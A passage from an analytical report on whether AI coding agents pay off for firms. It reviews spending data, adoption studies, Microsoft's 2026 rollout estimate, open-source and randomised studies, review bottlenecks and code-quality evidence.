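$$\frac{12 \times 11.95}{200{,}000} \approx 0.07\% \qquad \frac{12 \times 650}{200{,}000} = 3.9\% \qquad \frac{12 \times 8{,}000}{200{,}000} = 48\%$$

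A barely noticeable gain covers the cost of a basic subscription, but the heaviest users need a very large gain to cover theirs. Ramp's figures are averages over all employees, so firms where developers account for most of the AI spending spend more per developer than those figures show.

### Coding's share of business AI use and spending

Most figures on usage come from companies that sell coding agents, and their customers may not be typical. In June, Anthropic (2026) estimated that computer and mathematical work accounted for roughly 30 percent of the use of its Claude models, although computer and mathematical occupations make up 4 percent of US employment. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding accounts for 44 percent of traffic from firms that connect their own software to Claude, compared with 36 percent of conversations on the Claude website.

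Developers have since been moving from chat to agents. PPC Land reports that after August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14 percent in the direct traffic and fell by 18 percent on the website. Part of the rise occurs because Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic (2026) labels each one as a separate task.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, produced 64 percent of the tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. Yet only 17.3 percent of users at organisations had used Codex in the previous four weeks, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics, two of whom OpenAI paid as contractors. Among engineers, Codex produced 88.3 percent of all tokens, but its share of each engineer's tokens averaged only 26.8 percent. For legal staff, the two figures were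 17.6 and 1.9 percent.

A few heavy users can produce a gap like this. Suppose nine engineers on a team generate 10,000 tokens each by chatting, and the tenth generates 910,000 with an agent. The agent accounts for 91 percent of the team's tokens, but its share of each engineer's tokens averages 10 percent, because nine of the ten never used it.

Spending figures need the same care. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion the year before. Menlo's widely repeated figure for coding is 55 percent, but that is a share of the $7.3 billion spent on tools for particular departments. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* gives the amount as $4.0 billion, up from $550 million in 2024. As a share of the whole, coding comes to

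$$\frac{4.0}{37} \approx 11\%$$

Coding's true share of AI spending is probably higher, since general AI subscriptions and direct payments for models also cover some coding. Ramp saw spending dip in August among the heaviest spenders and suggested that engineers were on holiday, though prices were also falling. But coding does not dominate every kind of purchase. *Are we in an AI bubble?*, an analysis of Ramp's data, lists customer service agents among the largest AI contracts.

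Despite the spending on coding agents, only a minority of firms have rolled them out widely. In the McKinsey survey, about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents, meaning it had moved past pilots, compared with 47 percent for chatbots. The share scaling coding agents was 31 percent at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and 40 percent among the high performers, compared with 20 percent among the rest.

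Tinkoff and colleagues also asked about AI agents in each business function. The table gives the nearest matches to coding, customer support and contract drafting. The first column comes from IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The other two columns cover any kind of AI and include only respondents whose organisations use it in that function.

| Function | Scaling AI agents | AI cut costs in the past year | AI raised revenue in the past year |
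|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Service operations | 9% | 38% | 31% |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5% | 28% | Not given |

Software engineering is barely ahead of service operations in the use of agents. The 10 percent is only half the share that reported scaling coding agents, perhaps because some respondents don't think of a coding tool as an "AI agent". Coding's large share of tokens and money seems to come mostly from a minority of firms and people who use agents very heavily. Those firms are the best places to look for an effect, but their results are a poor guide to what a typical firm would gain.

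### An early start

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), an independent study of 128,018 GitHub projects, dates most of the adoption of coding agents to between March and October 2025. An estimated 15 to 19 percent of projects showed traces of an agent by mid-October, and 22 to 29 percent did by February 2026. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found that adoption was more than twice as high in a sample of new projects.

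A single experiment may leave a trace of an agent in a project. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 2,361 popular projects with pull requests from agents between May and July 2025. The median project had only one or two such pull requests in those three months, and in 42 percent of projects fewer than 5 percent of contributors were involved with them. Researchers have more than a year of data, but many projects hardly used agents in the early months. Agents have also improved so much since then that the oldest results describe a different product.

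Firms used scripted chatbots in customer support long before coding agents existed, though those bots could do much less. Other departments are now catching up with engineering in their use of agents. Among OpenAI's business customers, the number of people in legal roles using Codex each week grew 108-fold between February and June 2026, compared with fivefold for engineers, but the legal group started from a very low base. Non-developers make up roughly 20 percent of Codex's five million weekly users, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web. At OpenAI itself, departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20 percent of their tokens, and within another month about 75 percent.

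### Why results may not carry over

The success of coding agents may depend on how easy software is to check. Suppose a contract and a piece of code would each take two hours to write by hand, and an agent can draft either one equally well after five minutes of instructions. A developer runs the tests and reads the change in 25 minutes, which saves 90 minutes. A lawyer who has to weigh every clause needs 100 minutes to check the contract, and saves only 15.

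A firm can find out how much checking matters within its own software work by comparing the agent's effect on code that has thorough tests with its effect on code that has few. If the gain disappears where tests are scarce, it is unlikely to appear in contract drafting, which has no equivalent tests.

Developers may also be unusually willing to adapt their tools. They can write the scripts, tests and standing instructions that make an agent useful, while a support manager usually has to ask someone else to do this. Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical. But most people who use Codex at work have not changed their habits much. In one week of June 2026, about 67 percent of Codex users at organisations never ran two agents at once, compared with 11 percent of those at OpenAI.

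OpenAI doesn't limit its staff's usage, and the rapid shift in its legal and recruiting teams coincided with a company-wide effort that included training sessions. This suggests that a firm can create some of the willingness to adapt, but it must then count the training as a cost. Anthropic's report also describes a lawyer with no coding experience who used Claude Code to build tools that sort incoming legal requests. The case is encouraging, but Anthropic sells the tool and has plenty of experts to ask for help.

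### What a result in coding implies for other work

Much of the case for using coding to test the return on enterprise AI concerns how easily a firm can measure that return. This does not establish that coding is the use of AI most likely to earn one. Without that premise, disappointing results in coding do not show that AI will fail to pay elsewhere. Gross (2026), in *Enterprises keep betting on coding agents despite lackluster results*, reports a McKinsey finding that only a quarter of companies saw agentic tools meaningfully speed up product development, and that productivity fell in 30 percent.

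Cost alone can make the premise false. Suppose AI produces the same 5 percent gain for the $200,000 developer and the $50,000 support worker, and the firm can turn all of it into money. If the developer's agent costs $12,000 a year and the support tool $500, the returns are

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 12{,}000}{12{,}000} \approx -17\% \qquad \frac{2{,}500 - 500}{500} = 400\%$$

McKinsey's respondents also reported cost savings more often in service operations than in software engineering. The difference is only five percentage points, and the answers are based on respondents' own judgement, but the result doesn't support the idea that coding is the easiest place to save money.

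The opposite inference, that AI will pay elsewhere if it pays in coding, assumes that the other work shares the conditions that made it pay in coding, or that those conditions were not necessary. This is doubtful for contract drafting as long as a lawyer has to check every clause. The rapid growth in legal use shows that lawyers find agents worth trying, but it does not establish that agents produce a return. Other departments could also gain from the software that developers build for them, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence.

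Narrower inferences from coding agents to other uses of AI are safer. If a firm loses money on coding agents because its developers spend too long checking the code, it should expect trouble using AI for contracts, which are harder to check. If it loses money because of its token bill, it can infer little about a support bot that answers short questions. A study of coding agents is therefore much more useful to other departments if it reports checking hours and token costs separately, alongside the overall return.

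## How much more code developers produce with agents

Microsoft engineers who used a new kind of coding agent in early January 2026 merged about 24 percent more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise. This is probably the most useful estimate so far, because it comes from ordinary work at a firm that could see exactly who used the agents. Estimates from studies of public GitHub projects range from almost no gain to more than twice as much code, partly because the studies count different things.

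The earlier evidence concerns simpler tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments from 2022 and 2023 on GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company randomly chose which of 4,867 developers got Copilot first. Developers who used it completed 26 percent more pull requests a week, but the standard error was 10.3 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 public projects that set up the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Cursor was changing from a chat tool into an agent at the time. The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the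 gain had disappeared after two months.

### Microsoft's rollout in early 2026

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used records on tens of thousands of engineers to study two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which developers run by typing instructions at the command line. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, with completion, chat and an agent mode. The study therefore measures what command-line agents added to those tools, and the gain over having no AI at all may be larger.

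The main estimate uses a form of synthetic control. The adopters were engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January 2026. For comparison, the researchers randomly split engineers who never used either agent into ten groups and calculated each group's average number of merged pull requests per day. Both adopters and non-users had to have merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to how the adopters' output had moved with that of the ten groups over the previous 461 days, and used it to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged over the next 115 days without the agents.

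The engineers merged 24.0 percent more pull requests than predicted, with a 95 percent interval of 14.5 to 33.7 percent. An engineer who would have merged 50 in that time merged about 62 (interval 57 to 67).

The prediction would be too low if something else raised only the adopters' output, such as work on a product due in the spring. To look for such problems, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran a placebo test with a false rollout date of 6 October 2025. The estimated change was −1.1 percent, with an interval from −10.6 to +8.6 percent.

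The model did not produce a large gain when there was no rollout, which is reassuring. But the interval is wide enough to allow for a bias of several points, and a test that uses an October date can't detect something that began in January. The way the researchers picked the adopters could bias the estimate, because people are more likely to try a coding agent in a week when they have code to write. One busy week would not explain a gain that was still there in April, though a project lasting several months could.

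The estimated gain was 29.4 percent in February (interval 17.7 to 44.4) and 20.0 percent in March and April (interval 7.4 to 35.9). The intervals overlap so much that the drop could easily be chance, but it could also be a real decline of about a third. Four months is too short to tell whether the gain lasts for years.

Some of the extra pull requests were for work that engineers would otherwise have skipped. In a survey of attendees of an internal event on agents, one engineer described splitting a huge test project into five files, a change they "never would have taken on in the past". Each such change counts as much as any other pull request even when its value is modest, as with METR's Cadillac tasks. The study also did not measure code quality.

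### Weeks with more and less use

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another:

$$\log E[\text{PRs}_{i,w}] = \alpha_i + \tau_w + \beta_{d}$$

Here $E[\text{PRs}_{i,w}]$ is the expected number of pull requests that engineer $i$ merges in week $w$. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for the engineer's usual level, and $\tau_w$ accounts for anything that affected all engineers that week. The coefficient $\beta_d$ is the difference associated with using an agent on $d$ days of the week, compared with not using one. Engineers merged 15.0 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1 percent more in weeks when they used one on five or more.

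A firm might not get a 50 percent gain by telling everyone to use the agent daily. Murphy-Hill and colleagues call the result an association, because engineers may have had easier tasks in the weeks when they used the agents most. The time engineers spend coding also varies from week to week. Suppose an agent has no effect on output, and an engineer opens it and merges one pull request every day she codes. In a week with two days of meetings, she uses the agent on three days and merges three pull requests. In a week without meetings, both numbers rise to five. The data would show 67 percent more output in the week with heavier use, entirely because she had fewer meetings.

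The researchers cite a separate study of Copilot by Heilman and colleagues, which found gains even after controlling for effort. This makes it less likely that the whole pattern is an illusion, but it does not show how much of the 50 percent the agents caused.

Junior engineers and senior managers gained more than mid-level engineers, who merged about 21 percent more at three days of use a week. That figure is a little higher than the 15 percent above because it comes from a model that assumes a constant gain per day. The gain was also large for people in their first year at Microsoft, but some of them were probably still learning the job and would have improved without an agent. Cui and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced developers. This problem is less serious in their experiment because a randomly chosen group of similar developers did not have the tool.

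### Copilot CLI and Claude Code

Among engineers who used only one of the two agents, Copilot CLI users merged 24.9 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used it, and Claude Code users merged 11.4 percent more. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. It was unexpected because developers in public comparisons from early 2026 generally preferred Claude Code for work an agent does on its own.

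Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI, and it buys Claude Code from Anthropic. The three authors work for Microsoft and write that they were under no explicit pressure, but that their position may have influenced the study. They suggest that engineers used the two agents for different kinds of tasks, or that Copilot CLI suits the way people work at Microsoft because Microsoft helped design it.

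The two groups may also have worked on different products, since Claude Code went mainly to selected divisions and individuals. In addition, the comparison treats a week with one day of use the same as a week with five. If both agents helped equally on each day of use, but Copilot users typically used theirs four days a week and Claude Code users two, Copilot would appear about twice as good. A firm choosing between the two should not rely on this result and would learn more by assigning the agents at random to its own teams for a few months.

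### Agents in open-source projects

Researchers can study thousands of open-source projects, whose code is public, but they see an agent only when it leaves a mark.

In January 2026, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu published *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, which examined whether agents help less in projects that already use AI. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is the editor in which developers write code. Their staggered difference-in-differences study covered projects that began to receive pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. In 401 of these projects, the agent was the first AI tool to leave a trace, and the researchers compared them with 606 similar projects. Another 117 had already used an editor with AI, and the researchers compared these with 73 other projects that had also used one.

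| Average change after the first agent | Agent came first | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automatic checks | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a project gets most of the benefit from its first AI tool, whatever that tool is. But they note that the two kinds of project also differ in other ways. The median project with an AI editor had 740 pull requests and 423 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), compared with 122 and 68 in the other group. Larger projects tend to have more people who must approve code before it is merged, and that alone could limit the gain.

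The selection of projects could also exaggerate the gap. A project counted as having adopted an agent only if it had at least ten pull requests from agents. A project that tried an agent and then became inactive would therefore be excluded, while a comparison project that became inactive would stay in the study. The effect is probably strongest among small projects, where ten pull requests are a large share of the total.

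The effect on quality was more uniform. Complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow based on features such as nested conditions, rose in both groups, including the one that produced hardly any extra code. The agents may not have caused all of the rise, because complexity in the projects with AI editors was already significantly higher two months before the first agent arrived. This is less of a concern in the Cursor study, where the projects followed similar trends beforehand. In that study, warnings rose by 30 percent and complexity by 42 percent, but much of that came from the codebases getting bigger. When He and colleagues adjusted for size, complexity rose by about 9 percent and warnings did not rise significantly.

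More complex code takes longer to change, so a gain in output this month may reduce the project's output next year. He and colleagues found that projects added fewer lines after their complexity or warnings rose, and they think this is one reason the gain from Cursor faded.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) report the largest estimates in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimated that autocomplete raises a developer's commits by about 40 percent. Adding an agent that works alongside the developer brings the total gain to about 140 percent, and adding one that works alone on assigned tasks brings it to 180 percent.

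By 2025 it was hard to find developers who definitely did not use AI, so Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from the same week a year earlier. They chose pairs with similar activity over the previous 12 weeks and on the day of adoption. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, as a placebo test.

Demirer and colleagues' estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent is above the range found in the three randomised company experiments. In those, Copilot raised commits by 13.6 percent, with a standard error of 10 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +33 percent. Demirer and colleagues' method may overstate the effect, perhaps because people adopt a new tool when they are about to start a new project. The difference may also come from the developers, since a public site has many people who code only occasionally,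 and less active developers gained more. If the agent estimates are too high by a similar factor, the true gain in commits would still be large.

### Work in unfamiliar languages

Agents may change the kind of code developers write as well as the amount. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, May 2026, revised July 2026) compares how many programming languages developers used before and after they started using Claude Code. It covers 5,346 developers over 28 months and compares those who started between April and September 2025 with those who had not started yet.

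In the month developers adopted an agent, the average number of programming languages they used rose by 2.5, from a base of 0.9. On average, 1.2 of the added languages were ones the developer had not used earlier in the data. Developers who had worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range.

Quispe and Xu argue that a Python developer can now deliver a program in Rust without necessarily learning the language, by telling an agent what to write and checking the result. At a firm, one developer could then fix a problem that used to wait for a specialist, a benefit that a count of pull requests would largely miss.

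Quispe and Xu acknowledge that the causation could run the other way. A developer may install Claude Code because they have decided to write an app in Rust, and would have written it without the tool, though with more difficulty. The base of 0.9 also means that in some months developers changed no code, so part of the increase may come from developers returning to work after a break.

About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers ignored every commit that named Claude as co-author. They take this as evidence that they were not just counting the agent's own output, but the same result would be expected if people had begun a new project and written part of it themselves. Of the two researchers, Xu works at GitHub and Quispe was a research associate there. GitHub sells a competing agent, so it is hard to say which way that interest would bias the results.

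### Newer models

If agents raise output, a better model might raise it further. AI companies usually support this idea with benchmark scores. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems taken from real codebases, Claude Fable 5 solved 80.0 percent and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2 percent.

Hua's November study used the June suspension of Fable 5 to look for this difference in developers' work and found no sign of it. People who lost access opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the model's release, 5.0 while it was suspended and 5.2 after it returned. Ordinary upgrades within the Claude family had similar results. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark, but people who switched merged only 2.4 percent more pull requests, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Their code failed automatic checks about as often as before.

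Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. Their pull request descriptions did not get longer or mention more files after an upgrade, so developers do not seem to have moved on to harder tasks. That change may take more than a week, and the study compares only the week before an upgrade with the week after. Developers need time to discover what a new model can do, and a firm may need to change how it assigns work before the difference matters.

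Demirer and colleagues found that the effects of AI tools on output did follow the timing of major model launches. Their data start in 2022, when models still failed at many everyday tasks, so each improvement let developers use them for work that was already waiting. The two findings are consistent if the gain from a better model depends on how much of a developer's current work the old one could not do. Hua's interval also extends to about 10 percent, a gain that would be worth paying for. Hua's study does rule out forecasting output directly from a benchmark, but it does not address whether developers produce more with agents than without them.

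### Randomised trials of agents

Randomised evidence on agents is still limited, partly because developers now refuse to work without AI, as METR found. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving every participant some kind of AI. It randomly assigned 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. Both used GPT-4.1, which was more than a year old when the study appeared in July.

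The students had up to 50 minutes to program a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Those with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Then all the students had to add features with help only from the chatbot. The agent group did little better than the others on this task, although they started from more accurate code. They also scored much lower on questions about how their own program worked.

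A firm would therefore overstate the gain if it timed only the first version of a program and its developers later had to change the code by hand. How much this matters now is unclear, because most developers would use an agent for the later changes too. The students also built a small game from scratch, whereas most paid work involves large codebases that other people wrote. The chatbot was also weaker than one a firm would buy, because it could not see the user's code and gave at most five lines at a time. The experiment is better evidence about understanding than about the size of the productivity gain.

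### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Tool | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Randomly chosen developers without it | +26% completed tasks |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, 2024–25 | Similar projects | Three to five times the lines in month one, no gain after month two |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents, mostly from mid-2025 | Similar projects | +36% commits, or +3% after an AI editor |
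| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and agents, 2022–26 | Similar developers a year earlier | +180% commits with all tools |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents, early 2026 | Engineers who used neither | +24% merged pull requests |
| Hua | Newer Claude models, 2026 | Developers who did not switch | +2.4% merged pull requests (not significant) |

The estimated gain depends most visibly on which outcome is measured. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 percent but pull requests by 65 percent, for the same tools and developers. The pull request figure is the one to compare with Microsoft's 24 percent. In the randomised experiments on autocomplete, too, developers completed 26 percent more tasks but made only 14 percent more commits.

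Tools have also changed so quickly that results from before 2025 are a poor guide to what a firm can buy today. Murphy-Hill and colleagues give this rapid change as one reason why the gain they measured lasted, unlike the gain from Cursor.

They also point out that a study of whole projects measures something different from a study of people. A Cursor settings file in a project shows only that somebody tried the editor. Suppose four developers contribute equally to a project, and one of them uses an agent and produces 24 percent more. The project's output rises by

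$$\frac{24\%}{4} = 6\%$$

If that developer stops using the agent in the third month, the project's gain falls to zero, even though the agent worked as well as ever while it was in use. This seems to have happened in some Cursor projects. Output remained higher in months when developers were still adjusting their Cursor settings, He and colleagues found. Microsoft's study followed a fixed group of engineers, so later and less keen adopters could not lower the average.

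Then there is the AI that the comparison group already has. Suppose autocomplete raises a developer's output by 20 percent and an agent adds 24 percent to that. Compared with working by hand, the gain is

$$1.20 \times 1.24 - 1 \approx 49\%$$

The 24 and 49 percent figures would both be correct, but they measure different things. Earlier AI use cannot explain everything, because Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot for years and still gained 24 percent, while the open-source projects with AI editors gained almost nothing. That contrast more likely comes from the Microsoft study's newer agents, its focus on individual users, and the company's ability to see AI use that leaves no public trace.

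A firm whose developers already have AI in their editors can use Microsoft's 24 percent as a starting estimate of the increase in pull requests merged by its first adopters, but it should not apply that figure to all its developers. If 40 of its 100 developers adopt the agent, and they previously produced as much as their colleagues, the firm's total rises by 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 percent. The next 40 may gain less, since they were slower to see a use for it.

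## Why more code does not become as much more software

Merging a pull request is one step in a longer process. Someone first has to decide what to build, and the firm later has to test and release the result. Suppose a feature takes ten working days from idea to release, and coding takes three of them. If an agent makes the coding twice as fast, the feature takes 8.5 days, which is 15 percent less.

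The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers with several processors. If one stage takes a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}} = \frac{1}{0.7 + \frac{0.3}{2}} \approx 1.18$$

Even if the agent wrote the code instantly, the other seven days would remain, and the process would be only 1.43 times as fast.

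The blogger Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25 to 35 percent of the software life cycle. Doubling the speed of that work would make the whole process 14 to 21 percent faster. DX (2026), which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, cites Microsoft research that engineers spend only about 14 percent of their time writing code. At that share, even instant coding would make engineers just 16 percent faster overall.

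These figures probably understate what agents can do, because an agent can also write documentation or look for the cause of a fault. They also measure shares of engineers' hours rather than of the days until release, so they leave out the time a change spends waiting. A two-day wait for a reviewer adds two days to the schedule but no hours of work.

### A queue at the review stage

Amdahl's law assumes that the other stages take as long as before, but faster coding can slow them down. Suppose review accounts for one of the feature's ten days, including the wait. The team's reviewers can check five pull requests a day, and developers submit four. If submissions arrive at random and reviews vary randomly in length, a standard formula for a single queue gives the average time in review:

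$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{1}{5 - 4} = 1 \text{ day}$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of pull requests the reviewers can check per day and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive. If agents raise arrivals by 15 percent, to 4.6 a day, the average time in review rises to 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 days. The extra day and a half cancels the time saved on coding, and the feature again takes ten days.

The firm still gains something, because it now merges 4.6 changes a day instead of 4. But if each review also takes 25 percent longer, the reviewers can check only 4 a day, and that gain disappears too. Unreviewed changes then pile up until developers submit fewer of them or reviewers start to skim.

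### Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms

Chen and Stratton provide the best evidence on how much of the extra code becomes finished software. The August 2026 version of their study uses about 300 million work events from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells a platform for tracking engineering teams, and combine GitHub activity with calendars, staff records and logs of AI use.

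They also include records from Jira, a program in which teams list their work as issues and group these into larger projects called epics. A team resolves an issue once the code for it is in use. Chen and Stratton can therefore estimate pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage of work that remains at a later stage.

Chen and Stratton's staggered comparison is fair only if a firm's adoption date is unrelated to how fast it was about to grow. They argue that the date depends largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. That is plausible, but a firm that expects a busy year may speed up its legal approval.

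A revision dated 14 November extends the data to August 2026 and covers 655 firms. The table's figures come from Woodruff's account, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The August figures on review come from Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

| Effect of adoption | Assistants, August version | Agents, August version | Agents, November version |
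|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% (not significant) | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time in review | – | +49% (until merged) | +56.1% (until approved) |
| Comments per pull request | – | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues | Small, not significant | Small, not significant | +13.7% (borderline) |

Commits rose by 20 percent with agents and by 9 percent with assistants, the only significant gain from assistants. The number of completed epics did not change significantly with either tool. With agents, the share of pull requests for which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, and the share of workers who did reviews rose by 14 percent.

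The August data rule out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12 percent from agents. If the 23 percent rise in pull requests is exact, the pass-through from pull requests to resolved issues was at most 12 / 23, or about half. Slashdot's title, that firms did not produce more software, goes too far, because a gain of 5 or 10 percent would also fit the data. The November estimate of 13.7 percent is above the August limit. With a 35.7 percent rise in pull requests, it implies a pass-through of 13.7 / 35.7 ≈ 38 percent. The November data include five more months, in which agents improved and firms had time to adapt, but the set of firms also changed.

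Neither version shows that firms cut staff because of AI. The August estimates for agents rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so a firm could have cut one engineer in ten without the study detecting it.

### How lower quality creates a bottleneck

A longer wait delays software, but on its own it does not reduce how much a firm finishes each month. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects the quality of code as well as the amount, and the effect on quality can limit output. Each faulty change takes more of a reviewer's time, and the reviewers are mostly developers who could otherwise be writing code.

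A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. A team has 1,000 hours, and each pull request takes 8 hours to write and 2 to review, including any second round. The team finishes 100. An agent then cuts the writing time to 4 hours, and the result depends on how long the review takes:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1000}{4 + 2} \approx 167}_{\text{2 hours of review}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1000}{4 + 4} = 125}_{\text{4 hours of review}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1000}{4 + 6} = 100}_{\text{6 hours of review}}$$

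Developers write code twice as fast in all three cases, but the team's output rises by 67 percent, 25 percent or not at all.

The firms in the study did move people towards review. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate a 22.7 percent fall in labour spent on coding and a 43.4 percent rise in labour spent on review. If total labour stayed the same, a team that used to spend 66 of every 100 hours on coding and 34 on review would now spend about 51 and 49.

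Hiring more reviewers may not help much. People who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews, compared with an expected 17.2 percent if firms had picked reviewers at random. A new employee needs months to learn a codebase, and developers may learn it more slowly if agents write most of it. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who had an agent understood their own programs less well than students without one.

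Review may not explain the whole gap between pull requests and resolved issues. Developers also use agents for clean-up jobs and small conveniences that nobody would have listed in Jira. This work raises the number of pull requests without resolving any issue, even if reviewers have plenty of time. Chen and Stratton checked whether issues had become larger, using a statistical prediction of how long each would take. They found no change, but their check doesn't cover work that was never listed as an issue.

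### From code to releases and users

Demirer and colleagues also tracked the gain through to software that people can download. With all AI tools, commits rose by 180 percent, but projects rose by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. With agents that work alongside a developer, lines of code rose by 741 percent and pull requests by 65 percent, but releases rose by only 20 percent, as Quartz (2026) reports.

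The drop from 741 to 65 percent happens before anyone reviews the code, so a review queue can't be the main cause. Developers may be discarding much of what the agent writes, or submitting larger changes. The later drop, from 65 to 20 percent, fits a bottleneck better, though counting releases doesn't measure any growth in what each one contains.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to strong complementarity between AI and human effort, meaning extra code adds little unless people also do more of the remaining work. They also found that the number of new apps rose but usage did not. Faster review would not raise usage, because a firm can release an app quickly and still find no demand for it.

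### A firm that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what happens to reviewers, using data on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company placed no limit on AI use. It gave the researchers its data but took no part in the analysis.

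Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers can trace only part of that rise to each developer's own use of AI. They estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level, depending on how much of the change that affected all developers at once was also due to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests.

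The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it had 310, and about 99 of them had no human review, a ninefold increase.

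People also wrote less about the changes they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Chen and Stratton found nearly the opposite, with reviewers commenting more and asking for more revisions. Humans remained in charge of most reviews at the firms they studied, and finished work rose modestly. This company saw a large rise in merged changes, many of which no human had read.

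The gain also depended on the age of the code. After developers adopted AI, they submitted 44 percent more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent more in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. A bank with a thirty-year-old codebase should therefore expect a smaller gain than a start-up, although the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

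### Defects, rework and upkeep

He and colleagues found no sign that lighter review let more faults through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Woodruff reports that the November version of Chen and Stratton's study also found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

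These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but they do not rule out slower damage. The number of reversals can grow while their share stays flat, and at the company with the doubling target the number grew by about 40 percent. Pull requests that fix bugs increased 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. A fault that appears only under heavy load, or a design that makes next year's changes harder, would not show up within two weeks.

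Independent studies have reached different conclusions about whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. Popescu and colleagues (2026) found that developers later rewrite more of the code that agents produce, and Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI-written code adds technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder (both cited by He and colleagues). Agarwal and colleagues saw complexity rise even in projects where agents added hardly any extra code. But in a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026), code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to extend. A controlled experiment better isolates the effect of AI, though extending one program is a less demanding test than maintaining a large codebase for years.

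Practitioners' accounts are mostly gloomier. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, reports that Dax Raad, who created the coding agent OpenCode, finds his team spending more time cleaning up. Raad has an interest in praising such tools, so his complaint carries some weight. The newsletter also describes a company that now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior staff, and one of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described a similar rule introduced after outages. Such rules may prevent faults, but they also lengthen the review queue because fewer people can approve changes.

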